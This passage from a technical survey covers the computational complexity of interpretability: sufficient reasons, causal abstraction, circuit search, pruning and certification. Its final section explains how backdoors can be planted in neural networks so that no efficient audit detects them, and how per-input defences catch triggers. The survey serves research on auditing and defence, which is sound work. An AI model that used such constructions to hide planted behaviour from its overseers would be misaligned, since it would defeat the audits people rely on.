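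The length of the reasons depends on the model's average certificate complexity, which is the size of the smallest never-failing reason, averaged over all inputs. For the loan rule it is 1.5, because four of the eight inputs need one feature and the other four need two. If this average is small, the algorithm finds short reasons with a small error rate in polynomial time. Wäldchen and colleagues' hardness result does not rule this out, because the algorithm may fail on a small share of inputs and need not find the shortest reason for each input.

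The guarantee covers binary features and inputs drawn uniformly at random. Almost all uniformly random images look like static, so every photograph a user might submit could be among the small share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. The guarantee also helps only when reasons are short on average. If a model's output depends on whether the number of active features is odd, every reason contains all the features, so no short reason exists.

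### One set of features for every input

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study sets of input features that are sufficient reasons for every input at once. Requiring global faithfulness makes these sets easier to find for a neural network, although it made circuits harder to find.

This is because only one minimal global set exists. Every global set must include each feature that can, on its own, change the output for some input. It can omit all the other features, because altering them one after another would leave the output the same at each step. Testing each feature separately is therefore enough to find the minimal set. A single input, by contrast, can have exponentially many minimal reasons.

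| Model | Checking one reason for one input | Smallest reason for one input | Smallest set for every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Multi-layer perceptron | coNP-complete | Σ2p-complete | coNP-complete |

The reverse is true of linear models. A feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other weights brings the total close enough to the threshold for that feature to change the output. Finding such a combination is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

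The global set is easier to find but often too large to explain much. The loan rule needs all three features, and the digit classifier that Simas audited needed all but one of its image blocks. Counting only realistic inputs would give smaller sets, but the search was easy because it could change features one after another, and doing so can pass through combinations that never occur. Simas gives the smallest example, in which only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur and they require different outputs. Either feature is enough by itself, so there are two minimal sets and the researcher has to choose between them. When a logic circuit specifies which inputs can occur, finding a set within a size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

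Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, found that explaining single decisions can be similarly hard. They pair the model with a detector that labels each input realistic or unrealistic, and a reason has to hold only for the realistic ones. Their example is a decision tree that tells images of 0 from images of 1. Without the detector, a minimal reason for the tree's decision takes polynomial time to find. But recognising realistic digits is harder than telling two digits apart, and may need a neural network. With such a detector the search is NP-hard, because checking a candidate reason means solving a hard problem about the detector: whether any input both passes it and changes the tree's decision.

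*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) brings local, global, exact and probabilistic reasons into one framework. Each reason is a set of features whose score reaches some threshold, and the difficulty of finding one depends on how the score changes as the set grows. For global reasons the score is an average. In the loan example, it is the probability that two random applicants who agree on the chosen features get the same decision. This is 17/32 with no features chosen and 26/32 when the only chosen feature is whether the applicant owns a house. Adding a feature splits the applicants into smaller groups whose decisions are on average at least as uniform, so the score never falls. Deleting features one at a time therefore always ends in a minimal set for global reasons, but not always for single decisions.

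If the average runs over a fixed dataset, running the model on every row and comparing the results gives the score. Bassan, Huang and Katz conclude that minimal global reasons can be found in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The corresponding problem for a single decision remains NP-hard for neural networks, even on a fixed dataset.

This is the most encouraging theorem about input features, but a dataset score can be misleading. If no two different rows share the same values for the chosen features, the score is 1 whatever the model does. For example, a customer number would count as a complete explanation of any lending model. The result is useful when many rows share the same values, but even then it covers only the rows in the dataset.

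### Proving that an input can go

A global sufficient reason also lets us simplify the model, because every input outside it can be dropped. Simas describes a vehicle controller with eight sensors and three actions. Two sensors detect hazards. The controller brakes when both read 0, steers when only the second reads 1, and otherwise continues. The other six sensors are diagnostic and do not affect the choice.

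Without the second hazard sensor, the controller can't distinguish a situation that requires braking from one that requires steering. Averaging over the missing reading still gives a clear answer, to brake, but that answer is wrong in a quarter of all cases. A simplified model can therefore give a clear answer even when it has lost part of the original rule.

An engineer who can see the scoring formulas knows at once that a diagnostic sensor is safe to drop if it doesn't appear in them. If the engineer has only a compact logic circuit that calculates the scores, proving that a sensor is unnecessary means showing that no combination of the other readings makes it matter. Simas proves that checking one such deletion is coNP-complete, even with only two possible actions.

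The check can take polynomial time if somebody supplies the structure, for example a proof that certain inputs are interchangeable or a division of the scores into independent parts. Simas counts finding and validating that structure as separate work. A trained network usually doesn't come with such a description, so the researcher would have to find and validate it first.

### Replacing the network with a simpler model

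Dropping inputs simplifies a model only to a limited extent, because it leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. Researchers would often prefer a short algorithm whose steps correspond to steps in the network. Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and the central definitions come from *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018).

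For example, the seven-neuron network has a simpler model with two intermediate variables. "Any" is 1 if at least one input is on, and "Both" is 1 if both are. The output is 1 when Any is 1 and Both is 0. To connect this model to the network, the researcher specifies an alignment, which assigns a group of neurons to each variable and gives a rule for translating their values. Here neurons A and B together stand for Any, which is 1 if either of them is active. C stands for Both, and D isn't assigned to a variable.

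The simpler model is a faithful abstraction of the network if their outputs match and setting a variable in the model has the same effect as setting the corresponding neurons in the network.

| Input | Change to the simple model | Its output | Change to the network | Network total | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | set Both to 1 | 0 | set C to 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | set Both to 0 | 1 | set C to 0 | 1 | 1 |
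| 0, 0 | set Any to 1 | 1 | set A to 1 | 0 | 1 |

All the other combinations match too. A different alignment could fail. For example, if A stood for Both, the input (1, 0) would already contradict it, because A is active there and only one input is on. An abstraction gives a researcher more than a circuit does, because it gives a meaning to each group of neurons and predicts the effect of changing them.

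Adolfi and colleagues classify the complexity of finding circuits, but no published theorem appears to do the same for deciding whether a network has a small faithful abstraction. One lower bound follows from the results on checking inputs. The model "the output is always 0" is faithful only if no input makes the network output 1. Deciding that is coNP-complete, so verifying a proposed abstraction on every input is coNP-hard in general.

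The existing theorems cover related problems or special cases. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) studies simple models that only roughly match more detailed ones. It includes a proof that a nondeterministic algorithm can decide whether the mismatch splits into an exact abstraction and a separate approximation. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of allowed interventions multiplied by the number of possible settings of the external inputs. This upper bound is weak for networks because the number of settings doubles with each binary input.

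*Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (2020) shows that it is Π2p-complete to decide whether one causal model "can explain" another's account of a shared variable, even if every variable is binary. This relation resembles abstraction but is defined differently, so the result does not automatically apply to abstraction. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives a method for scoring a given abstraction that takes time exponential in the number of variables, but this doesn't prove that no fast method exists.

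*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) gives an exact condition on the coefficients of two linear causal models for one to be an abstraction of the other. Neural networks are not linear, and their nonlinear steps let them act as logic gates in the hardness proofs.

### When a match is too easy to find

In the seven-neuron example, each variable had its own neurons. In trained networks, information about one concept is often spread across many neurons, and one neuron can help represent several concepts. Researchers therefore apply a reversible transformation, called an alignment map, to a layer's activity and look for the variables in the transformed values. Most use linear maps, hypothesizing that networks store concepts as directions in their activity, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

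Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values they can take on actual inputs, the kind experimenters use. It assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that for every output, each layer has a state that produces it, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

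Under these assumptions, a layer's activity identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover that input, run the algorithm with the intervention applied, and convert the result into an activity pattern that produces the required output. The algorithm then describes the map and may have nothing to do with how the network computes its outputs.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues measured interchange intervention accuracy. They ran the network on one input, replaced the transformed values assigned to a variable with those from another input, and checked whether the output matched the algorithm's after the same swap. This is activation patching done through the alignment map.

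One task was to identify who receives something in a sentence about two people, such as "Juana" when Kristi gives Juana a mango. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two larger models learned the task. With a nonlinear map, however, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size before any training, when their weights were still random. The untrained models could not do the task, so the alignment could not have revealed how they did it. The scores came from held-out test examples, so simple memorisation of the examples used to train the map is an unlikely explanation.

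The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. A successful linear alignment is therefore better evidence about the network. But it depends on the assumption that the network stores the relevant concepts linearly, and researchers have found concepts that networks appear to store in other ways. A linear search could miss those, while a map flexible enough to find them might also succeed on a random network.

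Not every algorithm matched in practice. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, an algorithm that copies the first input stayed near 50% accuracy even with nonlinear maps, probably because those maps were not powerful enough. So the map's complexity has to count as part of the explanation. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, which suggests comparing a trained network with a random one at each level of complexity. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

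## Does settling for an approximate or weaker answer remove the barrier?

Settling for a circuit that is guaranteed to be nearly the smallest does not help much, because finding one is also intractable in most cases. Dropping the size requirement helps a great deal, because a handful of tests will then find a faithful circuit and one component it cannot do without. Most practical tools work between these two extremes, and their guarantees depend on how they test each candidate circuit.

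### Nearly the smallest circuit

Adolfi and colleagues consider five kinds of approximation.

| Kind | Guarantee | What it would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The circuit has at most c neurons more than the smallest, with c fixed | Accepting, say, ten surplus neurons in a network of any size |
| Multiplicative | The circuit is within any chosen percentage of the smallest, with more computing time for a smaller percentage | Paying for 10% first, and for 1% only if necessary |
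| Rarely wrong | The method is always fast and fails on only a small number of inputs | Using it on almost any network |
| Probably right | The method is always fast and makes random choices that succeed with high probability | Repeating the run until an error is very unlikely |
| Probably fast | The method is always right and usually fast | Waiting out an occasional slow run |

They rule out all five for the smallest sufficient circuit, both on one input and on every input. They do the same for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits. These results depend on P ≠ NP or similar conjectures.

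Allowing a few surplus neurons does not remove the barrier. Suppose a method always found a circuit with at most ten more neurons than the smallest one. We could place eleven copies of a network side by side and treat them as one network with eleven outputs. The method would return a circuit with at most ten surplus neurons across the eleven copies, so at least one copy would have none. The part of the circuit in that copy would be a smallest circuit for the original network, so the approximate method would have solved the exact problem.

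The multiplicative result rules out getting as close to the smallest circuit as we like, but for sufficient circuits the proof does not rule out an efficient method that always stays within, say, twice the smallest size. Suppose the network built from 1,000 people and 100,000 friendships includes 20 mutual friends. The smallest sufficient circuit then has 212 of the 101,002 neurons, and one less than twice that size is easy to find. The average person has 200 friends, so somebody has at least 190. We can keep that person, 190 of the friends, the 190 friendship neurons that connect them, and the input and output neurons. These 383 neurons are enough to keep the output at 1. We can therefore discard 99.6% of the network with almost no search, and the hard part is getting from 383 neurons down to 212. Other networks may not offer such a shortcut. For necessary circuits, Adolfi and colleagues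 prove that no efficient algorithm stays within any constant multiple of the smallest size.

The "rarely wrong" result also has a limited scope, because it concerns the number of failures among all possible inputs of a given size. There are so many of these inputs that a method that failed on one network in a million would still have far too many failures to count as rarely wrong in this sense. The result therefore does not rule out such a method, though an auditor might be very happy with it.

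Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method can approximate the best minimal circuit, meaning one with no smaller faithful circuit inside it. Their summary of results also lists as open the problem of estimating robustness, which is how many neurons a network can lose before its output changes. However, one of their proofs rules out additive approximation for robustness over all inputs.

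### Ten tests for 1,024 neurons

To get around the barrier, Adolfi and colleagues mainly propose dropping the requirement that the circuit be small. They look instead for a quasi-minimal circuit, a faithful circuit with at least one known component, called the breaking point, whose removal makes the circuit unfaithful.

To find one, we put the neurons in a fixed order and consider removing the first, then the first two, and so on until none are left. The full network at the start of this sequence gives the right output, and we assume the empty network at the end does not. We test the version halfway along. If it still gives the right output, we continue in the later half of the sequence, and otherwise in the earlier half.

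With 1,024 neurons, the first test removes 512 and the second removes either 256 or 768. After ten tests, we have two versions that differ by one neuron, one that works and one that fails. For example, removing the first 700 neurons may preserve the output, while removing neuron 701 as well changes it. The remaining 324 neurons then form a quasi-minimal circuit, and neuron 701 is its breaking point. On a single input, each test takes one run of the network, so a million neurons need only about 20 runs.

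The output may break and recover several times along the sequence, but the search still succeeds. It always keeps a working version at one end of its range and a failing version at the other, so somewhere in that range a working version must be next to a failing one.

This procedure doesn't guarantee a small circuit. If the first neuron in the order is essential, the search may return the entire network, even though all or nearly all of the other 323 neurons in the example may be superfluous. A researcher can improve the odds by using gradients to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the output, then removing the least important neurons first. But this heuristic doesn't guarantee anything about the size of the result.

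The breaking point is essential to the circuit, but it may not be essential to the full network. In the friendship network of five people, the neuron for P is a breaking point of the eight-neuron circuit for P, Q and R, but removing that neuron from the full network changes nothing. Anyone who wants to disable a behaviour therefore has to test the breaking point again in the intact network.

A similar search works for patching, where the breaking point is a neuron without which the patch no longer carries the output over. Both searches are tractable for a given set of inputs. The complexity of finding quasi-minimal circuits that are faithful on every input is an open question, because each of the ten tests would have to cover every input.

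### Four grades of minimality

Other standards lie between a quasi-minimal circuit and the smallest one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades with a small example. The example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components, whose values it combines by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

Component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. Equal values cancel in pairs, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for all four inputs.

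| Grade | Example | Why it has this grade and no higher one |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | all six components | Removing v₁ breaks it, but removing v₆ does not |
| Locally minimal | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any one component breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| Minimal | v₂, v₄ | No part of it is faithful, but v₁ alone is a smaller circuit elsewhere in the network |
| Minimum | v₁ | No faithful circuit is smaller |

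In the same network, the minimal circuit computes x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂), while the minimum circuit copies x₂. Both are correct, but only the minimum circuit makes it obvious that x₁ is irrelevant.

The grade can also depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. If we treat v₂ and v₃ as one component, then v₁ together with that component is not even locally minimal, because we can drop the merged component. Splitting it in two makes the same circuit locally minimal, although the network has not changed. We would expect a finer division to reveal more parts to remove. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* notes that it can instead turn a non-minimal circuit into a minimal one, and calls this undesirable in a measure of circuit quality.

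### Removing one component at a time

The usual practical method, greedy pruning, deletes components one at a time and keeps each deletion that does little harm. ACDC, an automated method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problem of finding small minimal circuits but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They think this explains why such tools often return something interesting that includes superfluous parts, fails on other inputs or varies with the settings.

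Hadad and colleagues compare how many tests each procedure needs. For n components, the halving search needs about log₂ n tests, and one pass of greedy pruning needs n. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but may take about n²/2 tests. With 1,024 components, the halving search needs about 10 tests, one greedy pass needs 1,024, and repeated passes may need up to about 525,000.

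Even repeated pruning can end far from the smallest circuit. In the XOR network, v₆ is the only component that we can remove first without changing the output. After that, removing any of the other five changes the output. Greedy pruning therefore always stops at five components, even though one component is enough. Hadad and colleagues make the gap between the pruned circuit and the smallest one arbitrarily large by adding many pairs of components that cancel each other. Removing one member of a pair breaks the circuit, so pruning keeps every pair.

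Pruning fails here because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. The component v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, a single pass of greedy pruning always ends in a minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit that lacked one of its components, c. When the procedure tried to remove c, the remaining components still included that smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have passed the test and the procedure would have removed c.

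Researchers can choose the test a circuit must pass, even though they cannot choose how the network's components interact. Hadad and colleagues make the test strict enough to guarantee monotonicity, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The circuit must match the network on every input in some region, whatever values the components outside the circuit take, as long as those values arise from inputs in the same region or a larger one. Adding a component to the circuit only fixes it at its true value, which the test already covered.

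The proof also needs a demanding condition. If one group of components can take certain values and another group can take certain other values, some input must produce both together. In the XOR network, v₂ and v₃ always agree, so no input makes one 1 and the other 0. Neurons in trained networks also tend to share inputs, and their values are rarely independent. When the condition fails, the theorem doesn't guarantee that pruning ends in a minimal circuit.

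### From a minimal circuit to the smallest

A monotonic test also makes it possible to search for the smallest circuit without trying every subset. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the full network fail the test. Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set, because otherwise it would lie inside a network that already fails.

Suppose a network breaks when we remove a, when we remove b and c together, and when we remove b and d together, and that every other blocking set contains one of these three sets. The circuit must contain a, and it must contain either b or both c and d. The smallest choice is a and b. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set that includes something from every blocking set, called a minimum hitting set, is always a smallest faithful circuit.

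Finding a minimum hitting set is itself NP-complete, so the problem is still hard, but good solvers exist for it. The blocking sets must also be found, and there may be exponentially many. Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets of one component, then two, then three, and compute a minimum hitting set for those found so far. If this hitting set passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest circuit. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, because adding more blocking sets cannot make the minimum smaller.

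The experiments used 50 images of handwritten digits, a network of about 30 neurons, and blocking sets of up to three neurons. Each image required thousands of tests, run in parallel on 14 processors. No pruned circuit was smaller than the bound. In some runs greedy pruning matched the bound, so it had found a smallest circuit, provided the test was monotonic. The halving search finished first but left larger circuits. The hitting-set method was the slowest, but researchers can use it to see how much larger a pruned circuit might be than the smallest one.

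### What a certified circuit costs

The stricter tests cover infinitely many inputs, so running the network on examples can't complete them. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which calculates upper and lower bounds on the values inside the network. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into cases and tightens the bounds. To compare a circuit with the full network, the researchers join the two into one larger network with a shared input and check whether the outputs can ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

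They tested four image networks. One recognises handwritten digits, one recognises traffic signs, and one recognises objects in small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates control values for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway. The components were neurons in the digit network and filters in the other three. A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.

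For each network, they ran greedy pruning twice on each of at least 100 groups of three test images. One run checked each removal only on the three images. The other accepted a removal only if the verifier proved that the outputs stayed close for every slight alteration of those images. A circuit counts as robust if it passes the verifier's check.

| Network | Components | Sampled: time | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Certified: time | Certified: size |
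|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| Digits | 31 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

The certified circuits were robust in 100% of cases, as they had to be, because the procedure rejects any removal it cannot certify. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the sampled circuits departed from the full network somewhere in a region of images that a person could hardly tell apart. Certification avoided this with only about three more filters, but it took nearly 13,000 times as much computing time.

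The circuit sizes stay similar only while the region is small. When Hadad and colleagues allowed alterations five times as large for the digits, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. For TaxiNet, doubling the allowed alteration raised the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit that includes almost the whole network explains very little, so a stronger guarantee can make the circuit too large to be useful.

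How fragile the sampled circuits appear also depends on what they have to preserve. The figures in the table are for preserving the score of the correct answer. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct digit to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled digit circuits were robust. These circuits averaged only five neurons, while the certified circuits had 12. Preserving only the network's decision therefore takes much smaller circuits, and fails far less often, than reproducing its scores.

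A further experiment kept the images fixed and varied the values of the components outside the circuit. Setting those components to zero gave circuits that were robust in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the network, and using their average values gave 33% to 63%. Certification shrank the digit circuits here from about 20 neurons to 17, perhaps because realistic values disturb the network less than zeros do. On CIFAR-10, every method kept about 65 of the 72 filters, and certification took an hour and a half per circuit. The verifier ran out of time on 31% of the checks of sampled CIFAR-10 circuits, and Hadad and colleagues left those checks out of the percentages.

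### Handing the problem to a solver

Programs can still solve many large instances of NP-hard problems. The best-known of these programs are satisfiability solvers, which look for values of yes-or-no variables that meet a list of logical constraints. They assign values step by step, and when they reach a contradiction, they record its cause as a new constraint so that they never try that combination of values again. On practical problems, this often lets them skip almost all of an exponentially large search.

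Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could use such solvers for the NP-complete local problems. For small sufficient circuits, the translation needs one variable per neuron to record whether the neuron is in the circuit, constraints that describe how the network runs on the given input, and a limit on the number of neurons in the circuit. A solver can also check robustness by searching for a set of neurons whose removal changes the output. The network is robust if no such set exists.

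The theorem guarantees that an efficient translation exists, but solvers may still do badly on the result. A solver given the friendship network still has to find the 20 mutual friends. We would need to test whether formulas from trained networks are closer to that case or to the easy ones, and whether they fit in a computer's memory.

Solvers help less with the global problems, which combine "there is a circuit" with "for all inputs" and so probably do not fit into a single satisfiability problem of manageable size. Greedy pruning with a verifier avoids the "there is a circuit" part because it doesn't search for the best circuit. The verifier only has to check the "for all inputs" part, once for each proposed removal. Each check is still NP-hard. Hadad and colleagues keep the checks manageable by limiting the inputs to slight alterations of three images and by stopping most checks after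 45 seconds.

Hadad and colleagues report that by early 2026 the leading verifiers could handle networks with about a million parameters and routinely certified moderately large image networks, though transformers remained a major challenge. The digit network in their experiments has 10,479 parameters, while the smallest Pythia language model that Sutter and colleagues aligned with algorithms has 31 million. So researchers can run pruning and halving searches on language models using sampled inputs, but they cannot yet certify the circuits those searches return.

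## What does cryptographic undetectability prove?

In the search problems so far, nobody was trying to hide anything. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a network, and a trigger is an input that sets it off. For some kinds of network, cryptographers can prove that no efficient inspection will reveal whether a backdoor is there. But a defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to recognise its triggers or make it harmless.

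### The examiner's game

Cryptographers define undetectability through a game in which a coin toss selects one of two training procedures. One produces a clean network, while the other produces an altered network and a secret key that triggers the planted behaviour. An examiner receives the network without the key and has to say which procedure produced it.

The examiner's advantage is the difference between the probabilities of answering "altered" for an altered network and for a clean one. An examiner who answers "altered" for 53% of altered networks and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.03. The planted behaviour is cryptographically undetectable if every polynomial-time examiner has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c as the problem size n grows.

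An undetectably altered network must be about as accurate as a clean one on ordinary data, because otherwise an examiner could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Triggers must also be extremely rare in that data. Undetectability covers every efficient interpretability tool too. For example, an examiner could run greedy pruning and inspect the resulting circuit, so the circuits it finds in altered networks can't be noticeably different from those it finds in clean ones.

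An examiner with black-box access can only choose inputs and see the outputs. An examiner with white-box access also has the full description of the network, including every weight, as does an auditor using circuit-finding tools. White-box undetectability is therefore the stronger guarantee.

Undetectability is computational if it holds only against efficient examiners, and statistical if it holds even against examiners with unlimited computing time. Statistical undetectability means that the two procedures produce almost the same probability distribution over networks, because the total variation distance between those distributions is the largest advantage any examiner could have.

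### Which networks the theorems cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) precisely defined undetectable backdoors and proved the first results about them in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company may still hold a key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few details of the application.

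The black-box theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Without the key, no efficient examiner can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some of these inputs does not help the examiner find new ones. The theorem does not rule out detection by an examiner who reads the weights.

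The white-box theorems cover only two training methods, both of which pass the data through random features and learn how to combine the results. The random Fourier features method uses randomly chosen waves, while the other uses a single hidden layer of random neurons. In both cases the examiner can see the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training.

The theorem for waves assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. These problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The theorem for neurons assumes that planted clique is hard on average, which roughly means that nobody can efficiently detect a group of mutual friends added to a random friendship network. Quanta Magazine (2023) observed that achieving this rigour meant focusing on relatively simple models.

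Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a white-box theorem for networks with many layers, provided that they meet three conditions:

1. The first layer compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m. Its weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
2. The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. If two inputs to these layers are a distance r apart, their outputs are between αr and βr apart, for some positive constants α and β. The ratio β/α is called the distortion.
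3. The network's inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The planted behaviour in this theorem is a collision, a pair of different inputs with almost identical outputs. A trainer with the key can find a colliding partner for any input. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one pair whose outputs are nearly as close. Up to logarithmic factors, the outputs of the trainer's pairs are closer than those of anyone else's by a factor of at least 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β/α). The total variation distance between altered and clean networks is at most about √(m/n).

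With n = 10,000 and m = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the trainer's pairs are closer by a factor of about 10^27 divided by the distortion. The total variation distance is about 0.1, a bound that needs no cryptographic assumption but is far from negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient examiner can achieve an advantage of about √(m/n), and that no examiner can do much better. An examiner with hundreds of independently trained networks from the same source could therefore combine the evidence and reach a confident verdict.

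An examiner with unlimited time could find collisions by exhaustive search, but finding them would not prove that a network has a backdoor, because clean networks of this kind also contain collisions.

The second condition excludes many common designs. Ordinary neurons set all negative values to zero, which erases the distances between them, so the theorem uses neurons that shrink negative values instead. A classifier whose later layers narrow to ten scores also fails. Bogdanov and colleagues report that a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues extends to some language models. However, that construction requires even the clean networks to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which ordinary networks do not have.

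### Judging one input at a time

Someone who runs a network can wait for each input to arrive and ask only whether that input is a trigger. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls this dynamic detection, as opposed to static detection, which judges the network without any particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study dynamic detection as a game over a class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

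1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but it may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can see the function's full description.

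The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The order matters: the attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Take the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could see x* first, they could choose the f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on another random input instead. This would remove an existing backdoor rather than add one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with a different random input, and could only guess which function it was.

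For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the largest number d of inputs on which the functions can produce all 2^d patterns of outputs. Rules of the form "approve if income is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule approves the lower of two incomes and rejects the higher.

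Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger, where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The confidence therefore approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d, written ε = o(1/d).

If the attacker can change the output on one input in d, the defender may be unable to detect the change. The attacker can choose d inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible, start with a random pattern, and flip the output on the trigger. The result is also a random pattern, no more unusual than the first.

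When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can check the function's output on an input against its outputs on other inputs. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, records the function's output on each, and uses only these records to predict its output on the input in question. There is about an 82% chance that f and f* agree on every sampled input. The sample is also large enough to predict f on a random input with an error rate of at most 0.5%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output. With enough repetitions, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

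A planted behaviour that affects very few inputs is hard to find by testing, but its rarity makes it easier to catch when a trigger arrives.

### Defenders with limited time

The prediction step may take exponential time, but for some classes, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in the class, to any desired accuracy, from random labelled examples. A defender can use such an algorithm for the predictions, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

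The converse is false, at least in a theoretical model where programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker cannot change one into another while affecting only a few inputs. Their class is somewhat contrived, and they have no natural example. They leave open whether Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth, which are thought to be hard to learn, are efficiently defendable.

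Efficient defence is provably impossible for general polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way to scramble circuits so that, if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

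Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's output on a single input and give the defender both that input and the whole circuit, but no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. The obstacle is entirely computational. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game, because one input in 2^n is far below the 1/d threshold.

Neurons can act as logic gates, so the result also applies to polynomial-size neural networks. It does not show that trained networks cannot be defended, because the attacker chooses a scrambled function from the start. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, although trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense. They note that the trigger would be easy to detect with the secret key used to build the altered circuit. Records of how a network was made could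 therefore help a defender even when inspecting the finished network does not.

### Checking the depth of a leaf

Christiano and colleagues also found a defence that examines how a function computes its output. It applies to decision trees with binary features when all inputs are equally likely. The defender follows the given input through the tree and rejects the input if its path contains too many tests.

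This works because a random input rarely follows a long path. It has a 1 in 2^k chance of reaching a particular leaf at depth k. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf at depth 30 or more is at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million.

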